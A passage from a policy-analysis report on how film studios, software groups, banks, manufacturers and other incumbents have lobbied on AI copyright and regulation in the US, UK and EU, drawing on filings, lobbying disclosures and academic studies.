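Unlike the studios, the image libraries did not ask for looser copyright registration. They accepted the Copyright Office's guidance, agreed that wholly AI-generated pictures should have no copyright, and asked for protection mainly where AI makes small adjustments such as colour correction. Studios want to own every part of a film, including AI-generated backgrounds, whereas libraries mainly stock pictures made by people. AI images that anyone may copy probably threaten libraries less than AI images that someone owns.

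### The software industry moved the other way

The Business Software Alliance (BSA) became known for campaigning against companies that ran unlicensed copies of its members' programs. In November 2023, BSA (2023) told the Japanese government that it had "long supported effective copyright protection". Yet on AI training, it has argued for copyright exceptions and against disclosure.

BSA's support for exceptions dates back to at least February 2019. On 6 February, BSA (2019) urged the European Union to adopt a mandatory exception for commercial text and data mining, which it called "a fundamental process in machine-learning". Eight days later, after EU negotiators had agreed on one, BSA (2019) applauded the decision. ChatGPT was still more than three years away, so the generative AI boom can't explain the position. But many software companies already relied on machine learning, which could.

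In January 2020 BSA (2020) answered the same US Patent and Trademark Office inquiry as the MPA. Both groups thought that existing American law could cope with AI, but they expected it to produce different results. The MPA stressed that unlicensed training might harm future licensing markets. BSA argued that training involves two sets of copies and that neither should usually be a problem:

- Copies that a developer makes to build a collection of training data are fair use, because the developer wants only patterns and correlations, which copyright does not protect.
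- Copies that exist in a computer's memory during training last for less than a second, so they are probably too brief to count as copies in law.

BSA limited its fair use argument to works that the developer had accessed lawfully and to outputs that do not compete with the training works. Its example was Seeing AI, a Microsoft app that describes photographs to blind people. Developers trained the app on millions of pictures, but it easily meets the second condition because it does not compete with any of them. An image generator that competes with photographers may not meet it.

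In 2020, BSA represented established software companies such as Adobe, Apple, Microsoft, IBM and Oracle. Its 2026 member list still includes Adobe and Microsoft, but also OpenAI and Cohere, which exist to build AI models.

In June 2026 BSA (2026) asked a California Senate committee to stop AB 412. It said the amended bill would impose large penalties on developers, deployers and integrators for failing to answer questions they often cannot answer. Like the bill's other opponents, it complained that no complete register of owners exists, and added that registration numbers almost never appear in training data. It also argued that the contents of a training collection can be a trade secret.

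The letter relies on the 2025 rulings in favour of Anthropic and Meta but leaves out the finding against Anthropic over its library of pirated books. A copyright owner would need disclosure to discover that kind of copying, and a trade group with BSA's anti-piracy history might have been expected to care about it.

In an earlier letter that month, BSA did support some cooperation with owners, in which both sides would agree on technical methods for owners to signal whether they allow training. Such a system would require owners to make their wishes known, whereas a disclosure law would put the work on developers.

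A company may not be able to rely on an exemption for licensed training. Adobe, for example, says it trained Firefly on its stock images, openly licensed material and works whose copyright had expired. Read literally, AB 412 might not have exempted a model trained on that mixture. A2IM and RIAA also noted that some artists doubt whether Adobe's licences cover AI training.

Whether BSA changed its position depends on how broadly one defines the question. Running a pirated copy of a program replaces a sale, while analysing a program to find patterns usually does not. BSA could have opposed the first and accepted the second all along, and nothing in its 2019 or 2020 statements withdraws an earlier objection to data mining. Still, BSA fought unlicensed copying and now opposes a law meant to reveal it. Its members' interests on this subject are those of users, and in June 2026 it answered the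 survey for commercial users of data mining in the EU's review of its copyright directive (*Response to the European Commission Evaluation of the DSM Directive*, 2026).

Another software trade group, the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2023), told the Copyright Office that some of its members collect public information to run search engines or assess threats, and others train AI on social media posts to predict securities prices. It said that still others publish valuable material and want copyright law to protect it online. An association with members on both sides would find it hard to support either a broad exception or a strict licensing rule.

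### The UK consultation

The UK has twice considered the exception that BSA favours, and rights holders opposed it both times. In June 2022 the government proposed to allow text and data mining for any purpose, then abandoned the idea after strong opposition. In December 2024 it opened a new consultation on copyright and AI, in which its preferred option was an exception for commercial training that would let owners opt out. It dropped that preference in March 2026, which the MPA welcomed.

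American rights holders had already criticized this opt-out design in 2023. The National Music Publishers' Association argued that an opt-out might violate the Berne Convention, the main copyright treaty, which forbids countries to make protection depend on a formality. Owners would also face a different system in each country. The record-label groups A2IM and RIAA warned about "geo-laundering", in which a developer trains a model in a country where unlicensed copying is legal and then imports it into another.

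The Digital Media Licensing Association had a more practical objection to opt-outs. The usual way to opt out is a file called robots.txt, which tells automated programs which pages of a website to leave alone. Image libraries can't block every program because they need search engines to find their pictures. An opt-out would also come too late for works that a model had already learned from. None of these groups offered to accept an exception in return for easier use of AI in their own businesses.

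The UK consultation also asked about computer-generated works. UK law has protected these works, which have no human author, since 1988. Protection lasts 50 years, and the law treats the person who made the arrangements necessary to create the work as its author. Companies that expect to produce a lot with AI have a reason to keep this rule, while companies that compete with AI output have a reason to end it.

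American rights holders answered a similar question in 2023, and most did not want copyright protection for AI output. The Authors Guild thought it would hasten the end of professional writing. The record companies and image libraries endorsed the principle that copyright should protect only human creativity. Of these groups, only the studios pressed the Copyright Office to relax its approach, and they still wanted to require a human author, but with a broader definition. On this issue, the studios' plans to use AI did set them apart from other copyright owners.

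### Samuelson's objection

In a November 2025 lecture published by Silicon Flatirons, Pamela Samuelson seemed to contradict the idea of a softening. Samuelson said the earlier fights over photocopying, home taping and digital audio tape usually involved one industry at a time, whereas "everybody's upset" over AI and every industry sector is "at least a little bit exercised about it".

The evidence mostly supports Samuelson about training. Even the studios, which made the mildest requests, had sued Midjourney and MiniMax by then. The software industry is the main exception, and Samuelson's remarks suggest a reason. Samuelson thought visual artists were at greater risk of market harm than programmers, because copyright protects software less fully than visual art and many programmers had put their code online for free.

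But upset copyright owners may still ask for little new law, because they can sue instead. At the time of the lecture they had 59 lawsuits under way, while Congress had held only three or four hearings. Samuelson thought the politics of AI and copyright had so far been less intense than some of the earlier fights.

Owners who are angry at developers can also disagree with each other. Samuelson pointed out that authors and publishers may both claim the right to license a book for training if nobody had thought of AI when they signed their contract. Publishers are in a stronger position to make a deal because they have the digital files that developers need.

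## What do banks, insurers, hospitals and manufacturers ask for as users of AI?

Few banks, hospitals or factories own works that AI developers want to train on. AI rules affect them mostly as deployers, so their filings show what companies ask for when strict rules would bring them little benefit and high compliance costs.

Banks told US regulators in 2021 that AI needed no new banking rules, and they took much the same position in 2026. Over those five years, they pressed harder for AI developers to do more of the compliance work. European manufacturers asked for a delay to the EU's AI Act and got one, but there is no sign that they had ever wanted strict AI rules. The positions of insurers and hospitals are harder to classify.

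### How much banks use AI

Supervisors examine US banks' internal controls even when nothing has gone wrong. Many of the banks' rivals, such as online lenders and payment companies, have no bank charter and are examined much less. So banks usually ask for few new duties and for non-banks to face the same duties as banks.

*How bottom-line focused financial firms are finding ROI in AI* (Kell, 2026) reports an estimate that financial institutions worldwide would spend 2% of their revenue on AI in 2026, about the same share as technology companies. Bank of America has a technology budget of roughly $14 billion a year, with more than $4 billion for AI and other new projects, and 90% of its staff use its internal assistant. JPMorgan Chase uses nearly 1,000 AI applications, from fraud prevention to document review, according to *Jamie Dimon leads new industry push to manage AI risks across banking*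 (Almazora, 2026).

Most of the benefit to banks is still to come. Almazora cites a survey in which bank executives expected AI to cut their expenses by 4.5% to 5% over the next two to three years. Only 11% of the banks said they could measure the savings yet. If expected use drives a company's position, as the payoff example suggests, banks had a reason to resist strict AI rules even before AI saved them money.

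### What banks asked for in 2021 and 2024

The American Bankers Association (2021), whose members range from small local banks to the country's largest, told five federal agencies in response to their joint inquiry that "new banking regulations are not necessary or warranted" for AI. It argued that AI is a technique rather than an activity, so a loan decided with AI should follow the rules that already apply to loans. It also asked the agencies to hold non-banks to the same standard.

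The bankers did want more guidance on what examiners would accept. They said that not knowing this had made banks slow to use AI in lending. They also wanted clearer advice on disparate impact, which is when a neutral rule puts a protected group at a disadvantage.

Three years later the American Bankers Association (2024) wrote to the Treasury together with 21 state associations. Generative AI was available by then, but the bankers described their own use of it as just beginning. They asked that any broad federal AI law preempt state requirements and "clearly exclude banks from any duplicative obligations". A bank that plans to use AI would want this exemption, but a heavily supervised industry with no AI plans would also ask for it, and the bankers cited the trouble that overlapping state privacy rules had already caused them.

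By the three-part test, banks have an AI plan but have not changed their position. They opposed new AI rules for banks before and after the generative AI boom.

### The dispute over model-risk guidance

On one question the banks' requests did move. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on "model risk", the danger of losing money through a faulty or misused model. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation adopted it in 2017. The guidance defined a model as a method that turns input data into "quantitative estimates", and it expected a bank to:

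1. keep an inventory of its models;
2. document how it developed and tested each one;
3. validate each model, by checking that the idea behind it is sound, monitoring its performance and comparing its estimates with what actually happened;
4. have an independent party review the validation;
5. get similar information from vendors about models it bought.

These steps suit a model that predicts whether borrowers will repay, but they work poorly for a chatbot. A chatbot produces text instead of an estimate and can give different answers to the same question, so a bank has no single correct result to check against.

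In 2021 the American Bankers Association was content with the guidance. It wrote that the definition covered machine learning and that the guidance dealt effectively even with models that update themselves. It also praised independent review as a "second set of eyes".

By October 2025 other bank groups were less content with the 2011 guidance. When the White House asked which federal rules hinder AI, the Consumer Bankers Association (2025), most of whose members hold more than $10 billion in assets, replied that the guidance was still a good foundation. But it wanted regulators to say that some kinds of AI are not "models", and that the lowest-risk models do not need independent review. It complained that examiners could fault a bank's paperwork even if the model had done no harm, whereas a non-bank would normally be penalized only for breaking the law. The Bank Policy Institute, which represents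 large US and foreign banks, replied that the guidance was "not the appropriate framework" for AI whose output varies.

This is the closest banks come to softening their position, but I doubt they have softened it. The 2021 and 2025 statements came from different associations. The technology had also changed, since the models the American Bankers Association discussed in 2021 mostly produced scores and predictions. The association had also asked in 2021 that regulators match their expectations to the risk of each use. Banks were asking for more latitude within a framework they had already wanted to be flexible.

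### What the supervisors changed in 2026

In March 2026 the American Bankers Association and the Bank Policy Institute wrote to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology about AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence. They asked for voluntary guidance that does not single out particular technologies, according to ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, BPI urge adoption of voluntary guidance for agentic AI use* (2026).

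On 17 April the three banking agencies replaced the 2011 text with a milder one, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The agencies expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They wrote that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism", although they can still act against a bank if its poor handling of models breaks the law or makes the bank unsafe. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving".

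| What bank groups asked for | What the agencies did in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Some AI should not count as a model | Left out all generative and agentic AI |
| No independent review for the lowest-risk models | Banks may simply list and monitor models they judge immaterial |
| The same guidance for non-banks | Still addressed to banks only |
| Allowance for vendors that withhold information | Acknowledged the problem, but still expect banks to understand and validate bought models |

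Banks had wanted the gap between their requirements and those for non-banks to close. The agencies narrowed it by requiring less of banks, and did not change the requirements for non-banks.

The exclusion left open how a bank should manage a chatbot. The agencies wrote that each bank should use its own risk management to decide the controls for any tool the guidance does not cover. They also planned to ask the public how banks use generative and agentic AI, according to OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the revision. The Consumer Bankers Association had argued that unclear expectations make banks delay AI projects, so the exclusion alone gave its members only part of what they wanted.

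The OCC (2026) filled some of the gap on 4 November with a framework for its own examiners, which uses the term "Super Intelligence" for AI, following a presidential order. Its sixteen components include testing, documentation, vendor risk and independent challenge, and they restore much of the old guidance in a new form. Under the framework, examiners should give more weight to the consequences of failure than to technical sophistication, so a simple program that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff write drafts.

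The OCC also told examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk, as bank groups had asked. In *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the law firm Morrison Foerster interprets the framework as creating no new expectations for banks. That may be legally correct, but a bank that knows what examiners will ask about will probably prepare answers.

State attorneys general did not want milder rules. In September 2026 they warned Congress that AI threatens the financial system. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) contrasted their demands with those of the federal agencies, which had spent the year taking agentic AI out of their guidance.

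### Which rules banks resist

In July 2026 the Bank Policy Institute and Institute of International Bankers (2026) responded to a consultation by the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally. They supported the Board's general approach of scaling safeguards to risk, and also wanted regulators to weigh the danger of not adopting AI, for instance to defend against cyberattacks.

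Their objections match how banks use AI. The Board had suggested that customers might be able to opt out of AI-enabled functions, and the bank groups replied that this would not always be practical. They also opposed detailed requirements for human oversight. Banks often use AI tools to monitor everything an AI agent does, whereas a person could check only a sample, and the groups said AI monitoring is more accurate in some contexts. They thought it unrealistic to record every use of AI, because vendors don't always tell their customers when they add it to products.

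All of these rules would be manageable for a bank with one chatbot but expensive for a bank with hundreds of AI applications, some of which supervise others. Like the studios' request to exempt tools trained on their own films, the banks' objections fit a particular planned use of AI. Banks' use of AI probably shaped the details of their position, though it did not reverse it.

### Moving duties to the companies that sell AI

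Banks buy much of their AI or build it on models from a few developers. They remain responsible for what it does, and they complain that developers will not tell them enough to manage the risk.

Banks' complaints about AI vendors have become a bigger part of their filings. In 2021 the American Bankers Association mentioned in passing that a vendor might refuse to test a lending model for bias, and that the bank might then have to drop the vendor. In 2024 the association wrote that vendors shared details "only begrudgingly" and often refused contract terms that would require them to be open. Community banks suffered most, but even the largest struggled to bargain with big technology companies. The association proposed a standard-setting body to deal with transparency and validation.

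The Consumer Bankers Association wanted regulators to use their existing powers to examine the work that vendors do for banks, and thought they should do so more often where a vendor withholds information. If regulators find a fault at a widely used vendor, the association wanted them to make the vendor fix it, so that each bank does not have to work around it separately. It also suggested that regulators look into requiring vendors to be transparent.

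By 2026 the requests were more specific. The Bank Policy Institute and Institute of International Bankers proposed standard disclosures about the data behind a model, which they compared to nutrition labels on food. They wanted a "shared responsibility" scheme that gives each duty to whoever can best manage the risk. As an example of how to divide duties they described Colorado's law on automated decisions, which takes effect in January 2027:

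- **Developers** must tell deployers what categories of data they trained on, what the known limitations are and how to use the system properly, and must report important updates.
- **Deployers** must notify the people affected, explain adverse outcomes, keep records, correct wrong data and let people ask for a human to review the decision.

The bank groups praised the division but did not endorse the law as a whole. Banks also want federal law to override state AI laws, so they might prefer a federal version of it.

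The groups also asked for relief from the Board's recommendation that banks plan for switching to another AI provider if one fails. They said a replacement may behave differently and bring new biases, and that there are few providers to switch to. They thought backup procedures and contractual protections should be enough where switching is not feasible.

This request would move duties from deployer to developer, which fits the prediction that companies that use AI will favour rules on their suppliers. Vipra and Korinek's worry about a few developers gaining power over their customers describes the banks' situation quite well. But AI is probably not the only cause. The Bank Policy Institute was already arguing in 2021, before ChatGPT, that regulators should look at how vendors manage their own suppliers. Banks also have a reason to want disclosure from any supplier whose faults examiners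 will blame on the bank.

Banks would also pay for some of what they ask for, since developers can pass their costs on to customers. They seem to think the documents are worth it, perhaps because they would otherwise have to do the checking themselves with less information.

### Equal rules for non-banks

When banks ask for the same rules to apply to non-banks, they seem to be trying to raise their rivals' costs. Banks already follow the model-risk guidance, so extending it to online lenders would add costs only for their competitors.

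The Consumer Bankers Association also argued that common rules for AI could help the public trust it. It compared them to the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978, which set out who bears the loss from an unauthorised electronic payment. The association said that certainty helped people trust cash machines and debit cards. The Bank Policy Institute and the Institute of International Bankers added that a systemic failure caused by AI is just as likely to start outside banking, so any new rules should cover critical infrastructure in general.

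Both arguments may be right, and both suit the banks. Banks were already making the same request in 2021, so it is weak evidence of how their later AI plans affected their positions. Some have also tried to reach common standards without regulation. In July 2026 JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, began recruiting companies for a voluntary coalition on AI risks, and more than 40 had joined by early August, including banks, utilities and transport companies, according to Almazora.

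### Insurers and hospitals

State governments regulate most US insurance. In December 2023, their insurance commissioners agreed a model bulletin that expects insurers to have a written programme for governing their AI systems, including those they buy. California went further in 2024 with a law that bars health insurers from using software alone to deny treatment as medically unnecessary and requires a doctor or another qualified professional to decide.

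An insurer that plans to automate claims has a clear interest in resisting strict limits on how companies decide them. This would be a change of position only if insurers had earlier asked for such limits, and they had no obvious reason to. Insurers also differ from most other users of AI because they price other companies' risks, and some have tried to exclude AI-related risks from the policies they sell.

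In health care, the Food and Drug Administration regulates AI that works as a medical device. The manufacturer is usually the developer and the hospital is the deployer. Someone has to check that the device still works well after the sale, when patients and equipment change, and each side saves money if the other does it. Hospitals are therefore in much the same position as banks, while device makers are closer to the vendors that banks complain about.

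Classifying the positions of insurers and hospitals requires their own filings, especially their comments to the insurance commissioners and the Food and Drug Administration. General reports about lobbying do not help much. In Axios' *How AI swallowed tech lobbying in 2025*, the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer named finance and health care among the industries that "suddenly" had to take a position on AI, but did not describe the positions. If Hoefer is right that the subject is new to them, many of these companies have no earlier position on AI, so their current positions would have to be compared with their older views on medical or insurance regulation.

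### Manufacturers and the delay of the EU AI Act

The EU adopted its AI Act in June 2024. Its heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include AI for hiring, education and critical infrastructure, and AI that serves as a safety component in products such as machinery, toys and medical devices. The first of these duties were due to take effect in August 2026.

In July 2025 more than forty chief executives, including those of Airbus, the chip-machine maker ASML and the bank BNP Paribas, signed an open letter asking the European Commission to pause the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems and general-purpose models for two years. The head of Mistral, a French AI developer, also signed, so the letter did not come only from users of AI. That month the chief executives of Siemens and the software company SAP called for a deeper revision of the rules.

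The Commission proposed amendments in the Digital Omnibus on AI on 19 November 2025, and negotiators reached a provisional deal on 7 May 2026. Parliament approved it in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, 2026). The amendments took effect on 27 July, six days before the first high-risk duties would have applied (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026).

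The delay was shorter than the executives had asked for. Duties on stand-alone high-risk systems moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those on AI in products moved by a year to 2 August 2028. Duties on general-purpose models had started on schedule in August 2025, so users of AI gained more time than the developers of the largest models did.

The amendments left most of the Act in place, and Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* describes them as narrow. They also added a ban on AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent. Linklaters' *Omnibus agreement* judges that the Commission proposed only modest simplifications and that the negotiators then weakened them, but it welcomes the delay and the changes for machinery.

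It is uncertain how much the executives influenced this. AI Law Wiki's *News-EU-AI-Act-Omnibus-Deal-May-2026* (2026), a weak source, attributes the deal to pressure from industry and member states. The official reason was that the technical standards and other support companies need to comply were not ready. A government could accept that reason without being much influenced by lobbying, and companies with no plans to use AI could have made the same argument.

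### The exemption for machinery

The Omnibus gave makers of industrial machines a more lasting change than a delay. Under the original AI Act, a manufacturer that used AI to stop a robot arm before it hit a worker would have had to satisfy both that Act and the EU's Machinery Regulation, a 2023 product-safety law. The Omnibus puts the requirements for high-risk AI in machinery solely in the Machinery Regulation, and the Commission has to write them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) lists the Machinery Regulation among the laws that the Omnibus amends.

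KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, from a German body that represents workplace safety interests in standard-setting, notes that this amendment came at short notice and was contentious for a long time. If the Commission's new requirements copy those of the AI Act, manufacturers will mainly avoid duplicate paperwork. If they are looser, the change will amount to an exemption.

Machine makers in Europe have a separate rulebook. AI in toys and medical devices stays under the Act with the later date, according to Taylor Wessing's *The EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), and the Commission is expected to deal with overlaps between the Act and other product laws by August 2027.

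Like the American bankers, who wanted to be free of duplicate duties, machinery manufacturers wanted their industry's existing safety regime to cover AI. But manufacturers had less reason than banks to ask for duties on their suppliers. Under the AI Act, a company that sells a machine under its own name with a high-risk AI safety component normally takes on the duties of the AI system's provider (roughly, its developer). It can ask its suppliers for information, but it cannot claim to be only a customer.

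European manufacturers and software companies have therefore consistently opposed extra regulation, or at least a second layer of it. Their AI plans gave them a reason to act in 2025, because the deadlines were close and the duties applied only to companies that make or use high-risk AI. This did not reverse their position, since they had not asked for strict rules before.

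## Do public records show that AI plans caused these changes?

Public records alone do not show that AI plans caused these changes. The film studios were already using AI in 2020, when they first urged restraint on AI and copyright, and a few of their requests match the ways they use it. But nobody can observe what they would have asked for without AI plans, so showing causation requires ruling out other explanations. That is hard, partly because companies can leave so much out of the public record.

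### What a lobbying disclosure leaves out

Lobbyists in Washington report to Congress every quarter. They name the client, estimate the money involved, choose a general subject from a fixed list and describe the work in a free-text field, but the form has no field for the client's position. Companies that lobby on AI file under a broader heading, such as trade or defence, and mention AI only in the free text, according to *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026), a report for the campaign group Public Citizen.

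Netflix, an MPA member, had 30 lobbyists in 2025 who worked on AI among other subjects. Monument Advocacy, an outside lobbying firm, filed one of the disclosures for the last quarter of that year. The filing shows that Netflix paid the firm and that the lobbying covered AI, but not whether Netflix wanted a particular AI bill to pass or fail. It also doesn't show how much of the fee was for AI, because the firm reports one sum for everything it did for Netflix that quarter.

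The free text in lobbying disclosures rarely shows what position a company took. Bloomberg Government's *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington Among Big Firms and Upstarts* quotes an entry for the chip maker Nvidia, whose lobbyists disclosed issues "related to international trade in the semiconductor industry". Anyone who knows that Nvidia wants to sell AI chips to China can guess its position. A film studio's position is much harder to guess, because it might want strict AI rules as a copyright owner and mild ones as a user of AI.

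### How many organisations lobby on AI

Tanglis and O'Grady searched six years of disclosures for mentions of AI, data centres and autonomous vehicles. The number of organisations was flat from 2020 to 2022 and then more than tripled:

| Year | Organisations lobbying on AI | Individual lobbyists |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 304 | 1,332 |
| 2023 | 594 | 2,210 |
| 2024 | 821 | 3,101 |
| 2025 | 1,024 | 3,570 |

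By 2025 about a quarter of all federal lobbyists had worked on AI at least once in the year.

These counts depend heavily on the search terms. OpenSecrets, which tracks money in politics, found 460 organisations in 2023, up more than 190% from 2022, according to ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress*. Tanglis and O'Grady's figures rose by 95% over the same period. By September 2024, OpenSecrets had counted 462 for that year, with months of filings still to come.

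A breakdown by industry is also available for 2025. It counts a lobbyist once for each client, so someone with five clients counts five times.

| Industry | Clients | Lobbyists hired |
|---|---|---|
| Software and services | 200 | 1,448 |
| Media and entertainment | 54 | 434 |
| Financial services | 58 | 382 |
| Defence (overlaps with other industries) | 57 | 259 |

The labels are rough. "Media and entertainment" includes Meta and Google as well as News Corp, Netflix and Spotify. "Financial services" includes the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which had 42 lobbyists, but excludes banks and insurers, which have their own categories. Still, many incumbents lobbied. The US Chamber of Commerce had the most lobbyists of any organisation, with 91. The Edison Electric Institute, which represents power companies, had 38, Siemens 34, Comcast 29, and Walmart and the American Hospital Association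 28 each.

Tanglis and O'Grady don't give this breakdown for earlier years, so their figures can't show whether banks or studios started lobbying when they started planning to use AI.

Oprysko's *K-Street AI Spending Boom Fueled by Startups and Big Tech* (2026) reports that lobbying firms earned more than $53 million from AI work in the first quarter of 2026, 36% more than a year earlier, and that more than 100 clients hired lobbyists for the first time. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* put the 2025 total at almost $130 million and called the fourth quarter's $37.2 million a record. The two analyses must define AI work differently, because Oprysko's figures imply about $39 million in the first quarter of 2025, which is more than Bloomberg Government's record.

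Lobbying may have grown since 2022 because incumbents were discovering a stake in AI, or simply because Congress started discussing AI bills, which gave companies something to lobby about. ChatGPT's release in November 2022 probably contributed to both, so the counts alone can't separate the two explanations.

### Comments and committee lists

Consultation comments show the positions only of organisations that chose to write, and those organisations give reasons meant to persuade. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which former officials of the US Environmental Protection Agency said they valued comments with data and technical recommendations. A trade group that knows this will offer a legal or technical reason before a commercial one.

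This makes the MPA's openness about its members' AI use harder to interpret. The MPA told the Copyright Office that it had a "uniquely balanced perspective" because its members both own films and use AI, so mentioning AI made it look more credible. The studios may have wanted mild rules because they use AI, or they may have mentioned AI because it helped an argument they would have made anyway.

In California, committee staff list the supporters and opponents of each bill. CalMatters combines these lists with testimony, but its data leave out 2019 to 2022, when many companies began to plan for AI. Its staff also have to judge which names refer to the same organisation. For example, they link seven name variants to the MPA.

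Public records also attach a position to a bill number, even if lawmakers later rewrite the bill. CalMatters lists the MPA as supporting SB 630, a bill about state parks, probably because the bill began as a film tax credit and lawmakers later replaced the text. AB 412 kept its subject, but its terms changed so much between March 2025 and June 2026 that a position on the first version is weak evidence of a position on the last.

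Official records of a bill's outcome can also omit the reasons for it. In California's *Senate Appropriations Committee Suspense File Hearing* (2026), the entry for AB 412 reads "Hold in committee" and gives no reason. The bill could have died because of its cost, legal doubts or lobbying.

### The EU consultation of 2020

*AI Regulation in the European Union* (Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith, 2023) comes closest to a statistical test of whether a stake in AI changes what companies want. It uses responses to the European Commission's consultation of February to June 2020, which preceded the Commission's proposal for the AI Act. Of the 1,216 responses, the study excluded those from private citizens, organisations outside the EU and respondents who did not identify themselves. That left 505, including 201 from companies or business associations.

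Respondents had rated, from 1 to 5, how much they worried about six risks of AI. They had also rated the importance of six mandatory requirements: good training data, record-keeping, information about a system's purpose, accuracy, human oversight, and clear rules on liability and safety. Tallberg and colleagues averaged each set of ratings into a score.

| Respondents | Concern about AI | Support for strict rules |
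|---|---|---|
| Business | 3.92 | 4.18 |
| Academic institutions | 4.39 | 4.54 |
| NGOs | 4.60 | 4.72 |
| Others, such as unions and public authorities | 4.57 | 4.76 |

Business wanted milder rules than anyone else, but a score of 4.18 out of 5 is still strong support for regulation. The Commission was also still asking about general principles, and no company yet faced a specific duty.

Comparing technology companies with other businesses is a better test of whether a stake in AI makes companies want milder rules, because technology companies had the largest stake in 2020. They scored 4.06 and other businesses 4.22. The gap is in the expected direction, but it is less than a third of the gap between business and NGOs, and Tallberg and colleagues could not distinguish it from chance. This is evidence against a large effect, but it doesn't rule out a modest one, because only 52 of the businesses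 were technology companies and not all of them answered every question.

Another of their results fits the explanation better. They compared countries' commercial AI sectors using an index of start-ups, investment and similar measures. The predicted business score for strict rules was about 4.4 where the sector was weakest and about 4.1 where it was strongest. Companies in a country with a strong AI sector are probably more likely to plan to use AI. But the index describes countries, not companies, and Tallberg and colleagues attribute the pattern to competitive position, because companies in such countries expect to do well in a common European market. Each organisation answered only once, so the data can't show anyone changing position.

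### Evidence in US comments

Tran and colleagues (November 2026) studied 40 US federal consultations on AI, covering proposed rules and requests for information. They started with 13,698 comments and dropped mass mailings, comments under two pages and files they could not read as text, which left 2,664. They used a language model to extract every source each comment cited, then compared types of commenter while holding comment length constant.

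Companies cited fewer sources than every other group except individuals. Universities cited 2.4 times as many sources as companies did, civil society groups 2.3 times as many, and trade associations 1.7 times as many. Trade associations also cited 3.3 times as many legal sources as companies did. Tran and colleagues suggest that companies write informally and leave the legal case to their associations.

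Connecting AI plans to policy positions can be difficult because the plans belong to companies, while the detailed positions come from associations with many members. The Motion Picture Association's filings, for example, don't show which studio wanted which sentence.

Tran and colleagues tested for "information capture", in which an industry gains influence by supplying most of the technical information that regulators see. They found little sign of it in the comments. Of the 779 commenters whose self-citations they counted, 38 made 55% of those citations, and the 38 included civil society groups and universities as well as companies. The data do not record what a comment asked for, so they cannot show whether companies that use AI want milder rules.

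### What insiders told researchers

Interviews can reveal what companies do not write down. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024 about how industry influences US policy on general-purpose AI. They interviewed congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks and advocacy groups, some of them European, but invited nobody who worked for a company that develops general-purpose models.

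Fifteen interviews touched on industry's influence over which problems and solutions policymakers consider, and 13 touched on direct advocacy. Ten interviewees mentioned influence through academia, and nine mentioned companies controlling what information officials get. Most did not think that industry had already captured US policy. They worried more about weak rules or none than about strict rules that protect large companies from competition, and only three discussed that second risk.

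Two of their findings affect how to read the public record:

- Large companies may have more say than small ones over what their trade association asks for, according to two European interviewees. Olson's figures on who pays for trade associations point the same way.
- Many companies that support AI regulation in public are much less supportive in private. So a mild public request could come from a company that is working against the rule altogether.

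The interviewees disagreed about why companies sometimes ask for rules. One thought some companies sincerely put public safety first. A former congressional staffer thought large companies like to turn their existing practices into law, which costs them little and forces competitors to catch up. These are informed guesses from people who watched companies from outside. The interviews were also mainly about AI developers, and film studios and banks may behave differently.

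### Other explanations for the studios' position

The studios' position has at least five other possible causes, and each would have left different traces.

Amazon probably did not cause the Motion Picture Association (MPA) to take a mild position on AI rules. Its studio joined in October 2024, almost five years after the MPA first urged restraint and a year after the association's main filing. In 2025 the MPA put more emphasis on getting permission before training. Netflix is a more plausible influence because it joined in 2019, before the MPA first urged restraint. But Netflix makes films and series and has long used machine learning to recommend them, so its influence would be an example of an AI user wanting mild rules.

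The studios spent much of 2023 bargaining with writers and actors over AI. The strikes that year don't explain the studios' position on copyright, which they already held in 2020, but they do help explain the studios' opposition to AB 2602, the California bill on actors' contracts.

Studios might worry that if Congress started amending the Copyright Act, it would add exceptions as well as rights. If that worry explains the MPA's positions, the MPA would have avoided even helpful amendments to the Act but accepted new laws outside it. Its record fits this explanation quite well. The MPA declined to endorse Universal Music's proposed right over AI training, yet backed the NO FAKES Act, which creates a separate right over voices and likenesses.

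Despite this fear, Charles Rivkin, chief executive of the studios' trade group, the MPA, announced in April 2024 that it would work with Congress on a law to block piracy websites. Site blocking is largely separate from fair use, so the studios may have thought it safe to pursue. The announcement also suggests that they still wanted strong copyright enforcement.

This explanation, like Techdirt's version, partly involves studios' own AI plans, because a studio that did not expect to use AI would have had less to fear from reopening the Act.

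The studios have resisted compulsory notices on films on free speech grounds since before generative AI, so they would probably have opposed AI labels on films even if they never used AI. Their commitment to free speech also explains the exemptions they wanted from digital replica laws, which would cover biographical films made with ordinary actors and make-up. It doesn't explain why a visual-effects tool trained on a studio's own films should be exempt from record-keeping, since record-keeping would not affect the content of any film.

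Copyright owners who expect to win in court under existing law have little reason to ask for new laws. Those with weaker claims have more reason to ask, and they did. Record companies, whose copyright does not cover imitations of a recording, wanted new subpoenas and a right over voices. The Authors Guild wanted a right over style, which copyright does not protect.

Two rulings for developers in June 2025 should have weakened the studios' confidence, yet the MPA still asked for no statute that October, so confidence may not be the whole explanation. But the rulings may not have worried the studios much, because their own suit against Midjourney relied heavily on Midjourney's output, which neither ruling excused. On training, confidence explains the studios' position at least as well as their AI plans do, and it would apply equally to a studio that never used AI.

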